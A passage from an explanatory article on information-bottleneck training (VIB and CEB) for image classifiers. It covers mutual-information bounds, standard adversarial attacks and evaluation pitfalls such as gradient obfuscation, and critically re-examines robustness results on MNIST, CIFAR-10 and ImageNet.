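# Information-bottleneck training for robust representations: adversarial attacks and multi-view learning

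## What an information bottleneck is and how robustness is measured

An information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards a machine-learning model when its internal representation of an input predicts some target, and penalizes it for any other information the representation holds about the input. In an image classifier, the input X is a picture, the target Y is the name of the object in it, and the representation Z is the list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Some researchers have trained neural networks this way to build classifiers that resist small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, and others to learn from several views of the same object, such as a photo and a sketch.

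*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from data compression and uses speech as one example. A transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the recording and still preserves every word, but it loses the information needed to identify the speaker. Because the parts of the signal that matter depend on the task, the method defines them using a second variable, the target.

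### The objective and what it penalises

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits (with natural logarithms the unit is the nat). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely classes have log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,Z), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Z when Y is already known.

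A bottleneck model computes a representation Z from the input X, then uses Z to predict the label Y. The theory assumes a different statistical order, Y–X–Z. The encoder, which computes Z, takes only X as input, so the true label and Z are connected only through X. In symbols, p(z|x,y) = p(z|x). A representation therefore cannot hold more information about the label than the input does. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, gives this data processing inequality as I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

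The objective is then to choose the encoder p(z|x) that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

where β ≥ 0 sets the price of each bit that Z keeps about X. Tishby and colleagues wrote it the other way round. They minimised I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), so in their paper a large β means little compression. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, put β on the compression term, as in the formula above, and there a large β means a heavily compressed code. The two conventions are easy to mix up. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, a tutorial, state the objective in the newer form and then, for Gaussian data, describe a code that grows richer as β increases.

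The penalty falls on all of I(X;Z), and that total has two parts. To see them, expand the information that Z carries about X and Y together in both possible orders:

I(Z;X,Y) = I(X;Z) + I(Z;Y|X)

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The assumption Y–X–Z makes I(Z;Y|X) zero, because for someone who has the input, the representation adds nothing about the label. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

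The term I(Z;Y) is the predictive part, and I(X;Z|Y) is the superfluous part, which is the information Z still gives about the input once the label is known. A representation is sufficient if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that it keeps all the information the input contains about the label.

Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits. One is the label, and the other is a nuisance, such as whether the background is light or dark. With β = 0.1, the possible codes score as follows.

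| The code keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z) | I(X;Z\|Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both bits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| the label bit only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| the nuisance bit only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-bit and two-bit codes both predict the label perfectly, but the second bit adds a penalty of 0.1. With β = 0 the two codes would score the same, because a purely predictive objective does not penalize a network for keeping the background.

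Substituting the split into the objective gives (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y), so the penalty also reduces the reward for predictive information. When β is 1 or more, no code scores higher than one that carries no information about the input.

In the two-bit example, the encoder can remove the nuisance without losing information about Y, but often it can't. Zaidi and colleagues work through a case where X is a single fair bit that disagrees with Y with some fixed probability. The best code is then a copy of X with random flips. If X and Y disagree 10% of the time, an exact copy of X has I(X;Z) = 1 and I(Z;Y) = 0.53, so about 0.47 bits are superfluous. But no code can remove any of them without also losing information about Y, because a single binary digit carries both the superfluous and the predictive information. If the encoder flips its copy 10% of the time, I(X;Z) falls to 0.53 and I(Z;Y)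 falls to 0.32.

### Why images need a bound or a substitute

This calculation can be done on paper for two bits, but it becomes intractable for images because I(X;Z) depends on p(z), the overall distribution of codes, which is an average of p(z|x) over every possible input. The other term depends on p(y|z), which is also an integral over all inputs. Tishby and colleagues gave an algorithm that solves the problem by repeatedly updating tables of probabilities, but it requires X and Y to take finitely many values and their joint distribution to be known. A 28 by 28 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has 2⁶²⁷² possible values, and a training set contains tens of thousands of them.

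Alemi and colleagues name two exceptions, discrete data (such as words) and data in which X, Y and Z are jointly Gaussian. Neither covers neural networks trained on images, so every method for training them replaces the mutual information terms with something computable, either the variational bound that Alemi and colleagues introduced or a different measure of dependence. If the replacement for I(X;Z) is an upper bound, a small value guarantees that the code holds little information about the input, but a replacement that is not a bound gives no such guarantee.

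### Attacks within a budget

Robustness here means resistance to someone who is trying to cause an error. Random testing is a poor guide to this because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

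Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to a real image under some distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed. Under the l∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, while under the l2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common l∞ budget for colour photographs is 8/255, about 0.031. Carlini and colleagues concede that these norms match real threats only loosely, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

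Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and an attack that misses fewer of them gives a tighter bound.

The simplest attack is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method (some papers write FGS), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

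x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the model's loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, and θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the same l∞ budget could raise it more. Although the method is crude, it caused a maxout network (an early type of neural network) to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Alemi and colleagues report that this test used handwritten digits and a budget of 0.25.

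Real loss functions curve, so a single long step can overshoot. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many short ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The step size α is normally well below ε. After each step, the projection brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a tester can restart it from several such points and count the model as failing on the image if any run succeeds.

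Even PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute some of its failures to the fixed step size and others to the standard cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying the model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. One of the models they tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept an accuracy of 79.67% under their improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% when the same method used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and targeted each of the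 nine wrong classes in turn.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is PGD with an automatic step size: it starts at 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on the scale-free loss, with nine wrong classes as targets.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the label.
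- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients, limited to 5,000 queries.

A model fails on an image if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. By 2022, AutoAttack was the standard evaluation on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

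Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues go further and call for an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. They argue that developers tuned every existing attack on existing defences, so a new defence may defeat all of them by accident.

The defence that has held up best under such scrutiny is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

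min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, a developer runs PGD on each batch, updates the weights using the resulting images and repeats. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. When Croce and Hein later tested a CIFAR-10 model of this kind with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop compared with the largest ones in their tables.

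Adversarial training needs several extra gradient computations for every weight update, and the model needs more capacity. It also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The model that Croce and Hein tested classified 87.14% of them correctly, while Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary network to 95%. A bottleneck penalty requires no attack during training, which is a large part of its appeal as a defence.

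### When gradients mislead

Most of these attacks follow gradients, so a defence can look strong because its gradients are useless to the attack, which then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation and distinguish three causes. Gradients can be wrong or non-existent because a step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable, vary between passes because of randomness at test time, or vanish or explode because the chain of computation is very deep. They examined nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and found that seven relied on obfuscation. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscation was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

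Several symptoms reveal the problem. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) used two that need only the standard attacks. One is accuracy that keeps falling as the tester adds random restarts. On a model without the problem, restarts change little. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. If the loss surface is flat or jagged, an attack's success depends on where it starts, so each new start can fool the model on images that earlier ones missed. A slight fall in accuracy is normal, but a fall towards zero means that the figure from a single run was an artefact.

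The other check uses a budget so large that the correct result is known in advance. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image mid-grey. All test images then become identical, so on ten equally common classes no classifier can score better than about 10%. Any robust accuracy above that shows that the attack has missed adversarial examples. Unlike most of the symptoms, this one is conclusive, but it doesn't measure how robust the model is at a smaller, more realistic budget.

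A third symptom is a black-box attack that does better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the model. The white-box attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge, so it should never do worse. For one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tables, the two versions of APGD left accuracies of 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%. The defence's original paper gave 52.4%. Small gaps are weaker evidence, since Square Attack also did slightly better than the gradient attacks against the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues on handwritten digits, leaving 88.56% where APGD left 90.57%.

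Athalye and colleagues list further signs of gradient obfuscation: one-step attacks outperform multi-step ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, a larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack success rate, and an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%. They warn that the list might not cover every case, but later authors treated passing these checks as proof that a defense does not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample involving noise, which many bottleneck models also use.

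A bottleneck encoder commonly maps each image to a distribution of codes and draws Z from it at random, so the same image gives a slightly different Z on every pass. The gradient from one pass belongs to one draw of the noise. The prediction that the attacker wants to change will come from another draw. A step that follows a single noisy gradient thus goes partly in a random direction, and the attack looks weaker than it should. The fix, which Athalye and colleagues call expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over many draws z₁, …, z_T at the same point before taking each step:

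(1/T) Σₜ ∇ₓ L(f(x, zₜ), y)

where f is the randomised model. The individual errors largely cancel, and what remains points towards images that the model gets wrong on average. This gives the attacker no unfair help. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep each fresh random draw secret, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from.

Popovic and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise of learned strength to a network's weights and that had passed every item on the checklist. They used adversarial training at ε = 2/255 on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under ten-step PGD, the network kept 65.44% accuracy without noise and 70.26% with it, an apparent gain of almost five points. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%, below that of the network without noise. At ε = 4/255,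 the three accuracies were 50.94%, 60.60% and 44.50%. The noise had therefore made the network somewhat less robust, which was visible only under the averaged attack.

Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step when they run AutoAttack on randomised models. Alemi and colleagues took a related precaution with the first bottleneck networks in 2016 by averaging each prediction over 12 samples of Z, so that an attacker would get a consistent gradient. This averaging does not by itself show how strong the attacks were.

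### The intuition under test

The argument for using a bottleneck as a defence is that an adversarial perturbation is a small, odd detail of the input, unrelated to the true label, so a representation that discards most of the input should discard the perturbation too. In the two-bit example, an attacker who flips the nuisance bit does not change the label-only code. Alemi and colleagues also argue that mapping each image to a distribution of codes, instead of a single point, adds noise that makes it harder for a tiny change to the image to have an effect.

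This does not obviously carry over to images. In the exact solution that Tishby and colleagues derived, the penalty for giving an input a particular code depends on how far the input's label probabilities differ from the code's. Two images with the same label probabilities can therefore share a code however different they look. The formula includes neither pixel distance nor ε. The objective also averages over inputs that occur in the data, whereas an attacker can choose inputs that almost never occur there.

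Noise that obscures a perturbation as the input is encoded into Z also obscures the gradient a tester uses to search for perturbations. A bottleneck model may do well under a weak attack because it discards the perturbation or because the noise keeps the attack from finding an effective one, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

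## The variational information bottleneck on MNIST and ImageNet

Alemi and colleagues made the bottleneck trainable on images by replacing each of its two mutual information terms with a bound that a neural network can compute. Their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), is called variational because it replaces two distributions that are too hard to compute with simpler ones, so that the direction of the error is known.

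### From the objective to a loss

Both bounds come from one fact about the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Eₚ[log p − log q]

This average is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive if they differ.

The predictive term can be written as

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)]

where E averages over images, labels and codes. The difficult part is p(y|z), the true probability of a label given a code. VIB puts a decoder q(y|z) in its place, a second network that takes a code and outputs a probability for each label. For any code z, the average of log p(y|z) exceeds the average of log q(y|z) by exactly KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)), which can't be negative. Therefore

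I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

In the lower bound on I(Z;Y), the term H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. The rest of the bound, with its sign reversed, is the standard cross-entropy loss for classifiers. Ordinary training therefore raises the bound, which is exact when the decoder's probabilities match the true probabilities of Y given Z.

The compression term is

I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x)] − E[log p(z)]

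The encoder supplies p(z|x) directly, but p(z), the overall distribution of codes, is out of reach. VIB replaces it with a fixed distribution r(z), chosen in advance. Since KL(p(z)‖r(z)) is not negative either, E[log p(z)] is at least E[log r(z)]. Subtracting the smaller quantity leaves a larger result:

I(X;Z) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log r(z)] = E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))]

The objective adds the first term and subtracts β times the second, so a lower bound on one and an upper bound on the other combine into a lower bound on the whole. Maximising that bound over N training examples is the same as minimising

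J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xₙ)‖r(z)) }

with z drawn from p(z|xₙ). This is cross-entropy plus β times a KL divergence.

The second bound is loose by KL(p(z)‖r(z)). Alemi and colleagues used a single Gaussian centred on zero for r(z). If the codes for the ten digits form ten clusters, their overall distribution is not Gaussian, and the penalty overstates how much information the code holds. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, tightens the bound by giving each class its own marginal.

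### Training a noisy code

For each image, the encoder outputs K means μₖ and K standard deviations σₖ. The code is a draw from independent normal distributions with those parameters, known together as a diagonal Gaussian. With r(z) set to the standard normal distribution in every coordinate, the KL divergence has a closed form, which public code such as *MI flow in VIB* uses directly:

KL = ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − ln σₖ² − 1)

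The result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information. To make it carry information, the encoder has to move the mean away from 0 for some images or reduce the noise, and both raise the penalty. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Once σ is small, each further halving adds about one bit. Minimising the loss therefore keeps noise in any coordinate where precision does not improve the prediction.

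Sampling creates a difficulty for training. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the encoder's weights would alter the loss, but it cannot differentiate through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick, which Kingma and Welling had used to train variational autoencoders, moves the randomness outside the network:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · η, with η drawn from a standard normal distribution

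The draw η doesn't depend on any weight, so training can treat it as another input. For a given η, raising μ by a small amount raises z by the same amount, and raising σ by a small amount changes z by η times that amount, so gradients flow back through both. One draw per image gives a noisy gradient that is correct on average, which is enough for gradient descent.

For prediction, Alemi and colleagues averaged the decoder's probabilities over 12 codes per image:

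p(y|x) ≈ (1/12) Σₛ q(y|zₛ)

They admit in a footnote that they had no particular reason for choosing 12, beyond an old adage that a dozen samples are enough.

### Accuracy on unmodified digits

The first tests used MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and produced a code of 256 numbers. The decoder was a single linear layer that turned the code into ten class probabilities.

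At β = 10⁻³, the VIB network misclassified 1.13% of the test images, against 1.38% for an equivalent deterministic network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave 1.34% in the same experiments. The closest competitor was a penalty on overconfident predictions, whose inventors had reported 1.17%, or four more errors than VIB. Alemi and colleagues trained on the validation images as well and do not explain how they chose β, so part of this small lead may come from choosing the value that did best on the test set. They claim only that VIB is a decent regulariser, meaning a method that limits overfitting.

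The best results came with β between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², where the bound on I(X;Z) was between 10 and 100 bits. Above about 10⁻², the error rose steeply, and the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten equally common digits. With very small β, the network overfitted because the encoder learned to shrink σ towards zero.

p16i (2019) posted a copy of the MNIST code online with a training log for β = 10⁻³. Near the end of the run, the bound on I(X;Z) was about 22 bits and the bound on I(Z;Y) was 3.2 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3. The error was 1.6% to 1.8% when the network predicted from one code and 1.1% to 1.2% when it averaged over 12. In that run, then, a single draw did worse than the deterministic baseline, and averaging accounted for the whole advantage.

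Alemi and colleagues also trained networks whose code had only two numbers, so that they could plot each image's code as an ellipse. These networks were less accurate, but they make the effect of β visible:

| β | Error from one code | Error from 12 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.24% | 3.18% |
| 10⁻¹ | 4.32% | 3.44% |
| 1 | 62.81% | 33.82% |

As β rises, the ellipses grow relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, the ellipses for images of the same digit overlap heavily while those for different digits mostly stay apart, so one can tell from a code which digit it represents but not which image it came from. At β = 1, the ellipses for different digits overlap too. The result at β = 0.1 gives some hope for robustness, because if the codes for two handwritten 3s are indistinguishable, the codes for a clean 3 and a slightly altered one might be too. But the overlap was seen only among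 ordinary handwritten images, which don't include any altered by an attacker.

### Attacks on the digit classifiers

For the robustness tests, Alemi and colleagues compared VIB networks at many values of β with a deterministic network and a dropout network. All the networks classified more than 98.4% of unmodified test images correctly. They attacked the VIB networks using the 12-code average and also in a "mean mode" with σ set to zero. The two modes gave no noticeable difference, which suggests that the networks' resistance to these attacks did not come from noise at test time. However, Korshunova and colleagues did find a difference between the modes when they retested the method in 2021.

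The first attack was FGSM, on the first 1,000 test images. For each β, the authors trained three networks and attacked each three times. The deterministic network's accuracy fell to about 5% at ε = 0.35 and about 1% at ε = 0.5. The dropout network's accuracy fell to about 16% and 5%. VIB networks were more accurate than both, and the difference grew with β. The authors took this as a sign that the networks were learning to ignore more of the perturbation, even though the training data included no adversarial examples.

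The paper plots these results as the VIB network's accuracy divided by the baseline's. If the baseline's accuracy is 1%, a tenfold improvement means 10%, which is what guessing achieves on ten digits. The perturbations were also very large. The network received pixels scaled from −1 to 1, and the paper does not state whether ε refers to that scale or to the more common one from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey on the 0-to-1 scale, but it covers only a quarter of the brightness range on the −1-to-1 scale.

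Another weakness is that FGSM takes only one gradient step, and the paper includes no multi-step gradient attack under the same per-pixel limit. The FGSM curves therefore show that VIB changed the gradient at the original image, or how useful it is to follow, but not whether adversarial examples within that limit became rarer.

The second attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016, was much stronger and found smaller successful perturbations than any earlier method. It runs an optimiser on the pixels to minimise the sum of the L2 length of the change and C times a term that stays high until the model gives the wrong answer. The constant C sets the weight given to success relative to size. Carlini and Wagner shared their code, so Alemi and colleagues could use the original settings, including the limits on C and on the number of iterations.

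The first attacks were meant to make the networks classify the first ten zeros in the test set as ones, a pairing chosen because people find those two digits the least alike. Small changes fooled the deterministic networks. Against VIB networks with a reasonably large β, the attack often ran out of iterations before finding an adversarial example, and when it succeeded, it needed a larger change. As β rose, the attack altered fewer pixels but changed those pixels more.

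When attacked on the first 1,000 test images, which included all ten digits, the deterministic and dropout networks had 0% accuracy. This held for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, and for untargeted attacks, which may produce any wrong label. VIB networks were significantly more accurate over a broad range of β.

The accuracy in this result, which looks like the best evidence in the paper, differs from robust accuracy at a fixed ε because the attack has no limit on the size of the change. It looks for the smallest change that works, however large. Such a change exists for every image, since an attacker with no limit could repaint a zero as a one, so the search failed on each image that the VIB network still classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues list such failures as a sign of gradient obfuscation, but they are not conclusive here, because the cap on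 C may have kept the optimiser from accepting very large changes. Even so, the result can't show whether the network is hard to fool or only makes successful changes hard for the attack to find.

### ImageNet

For the ImageNet experiment, which used photographs in 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues used VIB to train only the last part of the classifier. They took a published network, Inception ResNet V2, that classified 80.4% of the validation images correctly. They ran every training image through it and saved the 1,536 numbers from its second-to-last layer. They then trained a smaller network on these features, with two layers of 1,024 units, a noisy code of 1,024 numbers and a linear decoder.

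At β = 0.01, this network reached 80.12% accuracy with a code that held about 45 bits per image. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes about 10 bits. The compression is impressive, because with β = 0 the code held over 10,000 bits and accuracy was slightly lower, at 78.87%. A deterministic version of the added layers reached 78.75%.

For the attack, the authors took the 30 of the first 40 validation images that the VIB network classified correctly. They used the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack to try to make every one of them a "soccer ball". Alemi and colleagues report these averages, for sets of images that differed slightly because each network had to classify its images correctly to begin with:

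| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Attacks that produced "soccer ball" | L2 size of change | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Inception ResNet V2 | 80.4% | 100% | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| Deterministic layers on its features | 78.75% | 100% | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| VIB layers on its features, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | 56.7% | 43.27 | 0.92 |

The attack missed its target class in 13 of the 30 images, and the average perturbation against VIB was 6.7 times as large as against the deterministic layers. The 6.7 figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because adding deterministic layers had made the original network easier to attack. The VIB perturbation was three times as large as the one against the original network. People could see the VIB perturbation in many of the images, while the changes that fooled the other two networks were hardly noticeable.

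The 13 misses are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. According to the paper's figure caption, all 30 attacks changed the network's answer, so the 13 images counted as resisting the attack were still misclassified, just not as a soccer ball. A footnote more cautiously describes such errors as frequent and the result as "a form of 'partial' robustness". If the caption is right, the VIB network's accuracy on the attacked images was 0%, the same as for the deterministic networks. Resisting a chosen target helps when an attacker needs a specific error, such as getting one face accepted as another, but the classifier still gives wrong answers.

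Thirty images is also a very small sample. With misses on 13 of the 30 images, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is roughly 27% to 61%. The result also covers only one trained network and one target class, and some target classes may be much easier to reach than others.

Another difficulty is that the attacker changed the pixels, but the bottleneck received only the features that the original network computed from them. That network had not been trained to resist attacks, and a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in its features. The changed features may look like evidence for a different object, which a code trained to keep label information would tend to preserve.

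### Robustness with no penalty

One MNIST result doesn't fit the bottleneck explanation. VIB networks resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack surprisingly well even as β approached 0, and they behaved the same at β = 10⁻¹¹ as at β = 0. At β = 0, the loss is plain cross-entropy, which doesn't reward the network for discarding information. Yet the deterministic network, which had the same form without the noise, scored 0%.

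Alemi and colleagues explain this by the shape of the classifier. Averaging a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, over Gaussian noise changes the result. Let W be the decoder's weights, Σ the covariance of the noise and s the vector of class probabilities at the mean code μ. Using a second-order approximation, they show that the log of the averaged probability for class y is, approximately, at least

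log s_y − ½ tr( W Σ Wᵀ [diag(s) − s sᵀ] )

The first term is what a deterministic network would output. The second corrects for the noise, and they argue that it makes the classifier approximately quadratic for every finite β. They then cite theoretical work according to which quadratic classifiers have a greater capacity for robustness than linear ones.

Their citation for that is *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which relates a classifier's robustness to random noise to the curvature of its decision boundary. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), compares linear and quadratic classifiers directly. It uses small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with all the pixels very slightly brighter in one class and darker in the other. A linear classifier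 can get every image right by adding up the brightness, but a barely visible change in brightness then flips its answer. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so an attacker has to alter the line itself to fool it.

The example shows why a more flexible classifier might be more robust, but the theorems behind it only set upper limits on how robust a linear or quadratic classifier can be on a two-class problem. A higher limit for quadratic classifiers doesn't mean training will find one that comes near it. In the VIB networks, the quadratic form also applies only to the step from code to label. A deep encoder comes before that step, so the network as a whole is not a linear or quadratic function of the pixels.

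The explanation is also weakest near β = 0, where it is most needed. The paper reports that as β approaches 0, training drives the noise towards zero and the network becomes nearly deterministic. The correction term is proportional to Σ, so it shrinks with the noise, leaving the deterministic classifier that the attack defeated every time. Something other than compression must have stopped the attack at β = 0, and it may also have contributed at higher values of β, where the paper credits the bottleneck.

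## The conditional entropy bottleneck on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

VIB penalizes all the information a network's code holds about the image, including the part that identifies the label. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) proposed CEB, which penalizes only the superfluous part, I(X;Z|Y). *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) went much further than earlier claims for VIB. It claimed that CEB networks trained without adversarial examples resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 better than an adversarially trained network did.

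### The same objective with a different penalty

On paper, the change makes no difference to which code is best. Splitting I(X;Z) into its predictive and superfluous parts turned the original objective into

(1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y)

For any β below 1, dividing by 1 − β keeps the ranking of codes and gives

I(Z;Y) − e^(−ρ) I(X;Z|Y), with e^(−ρ) = β / (1 − β)

The new control ρ can be any real number. A large ρ switches the penalty off, and lowering it increases compression. At ρ = 0 the two terms have equal weight, which corresponds to β = 0.5. The values of β that worked best for VIB on MNIST, 10⁻³ to 10⁻², correspond to ρ from about 6.9 to 4.6.

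In the earlier two-bit example, β = 0.1 makes e^(−ρ) equal to 1/9. The code with both bits now scores 0.89, the label-only code 1, the nuisance-only code −0.11 and the empty code 0. Each is the old score divided by 0.9. The label-only code is no longer penalized, because it contains no superfluous information.

This makes the penalty easier to interpret, because it measures only superfluous information. Fischer aims for the point where I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so that the code holds all the label information in the image and nothing else. With ten equally common classes and one definite label per image, that is 3.3 bits. He expects a sufficiently powerful network to reach this point at ρ = 0. No network can reach it when the labels are ambiguous, as in the earlier example of a bit that disagrees with its label 10% of the time.

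Fischer hypothesizes that robustness follows from this, but does not derive it. His intuition is that a compressed code weights each image feature according to how useful it is for prediction. An attacker who relies on a barely useful feature would then have to change it a lot, perhaps by more than the budget allows.

### A marginal for each class

I(X;Z|Y) is as intractable as I(X;Z), so CEB also needs a bound. The difficult part this time is p(z|y), the distribution of codes within one class. CEB replaces it with a learned distribution q(z|y):

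I(X;Z|Y) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log q(z|y)]

The bound is too high by the average of KL(p(z|y)‖q(z|y)), which is zero if q(z|y) matches the codes of every class. Using VIB's single marginal r(z) here instead would make the bound too high by

I(Z;Y) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

Even with a perfect r(z), the first term would remain, and it is 3.3 bits for a code that identifies one of ten equally common classes. The class-conditional marginal gives a tighter bound in this sense, and Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the bottleneck objective than VIB.

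That description needs a qualification, because VIB uses r(z) to bound I(X;Z), which is supposed to include I(Z;Y). Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, compared the complete losses. Let D be the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities for a code and the decoder's. With both losses scaled so that the compression term has weight 1, they exceed the exact objective by

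VIB: KL(p(z)‖r(z)) + D/β

CEB: E[KL(p(z|y)‖q(z|y))] + (1/β − 1) D

An imperfect decoder loosens CEB's bound less than VIB's, but CEB has to model each class separately. If VIB's r(z) can be any mixture of the class distributions available to CEB, modelling the mixture is never harder than modelling its parts. Either loss can therefore be tighter. CEB's is likely to be tighter than that of the VIB networks of Alemi and colleagues, which used a single Gaussian to cover the clusters of all ten digits.

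Fischer compared CEB and VIB on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained four deterministic networks and four networks for each method at every whole-number ρ from −1 to 5, for a total of 60. He gave VIB a learned marginal made of 240 Gaussians, because a single Gaussian would have handicapped it. CEB was still more accurate at every ρ and resisted targeted PGD better, yet a lower bound on I(X;Z) was nearly the same for both methods. At ρ = 0, this bound was 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) for both, and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 35.8% of the time against each, compared with 100% against the deterministic network.

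Geiger and Fischer conclude that a tighter bound does not explain CEB's better performance. They suggest that its loss may shape the code in useful ways that the exact objective does not require. If so, a good result for CEB is only indirect evidence that compression helps.

### Noise, class means and a squared distance

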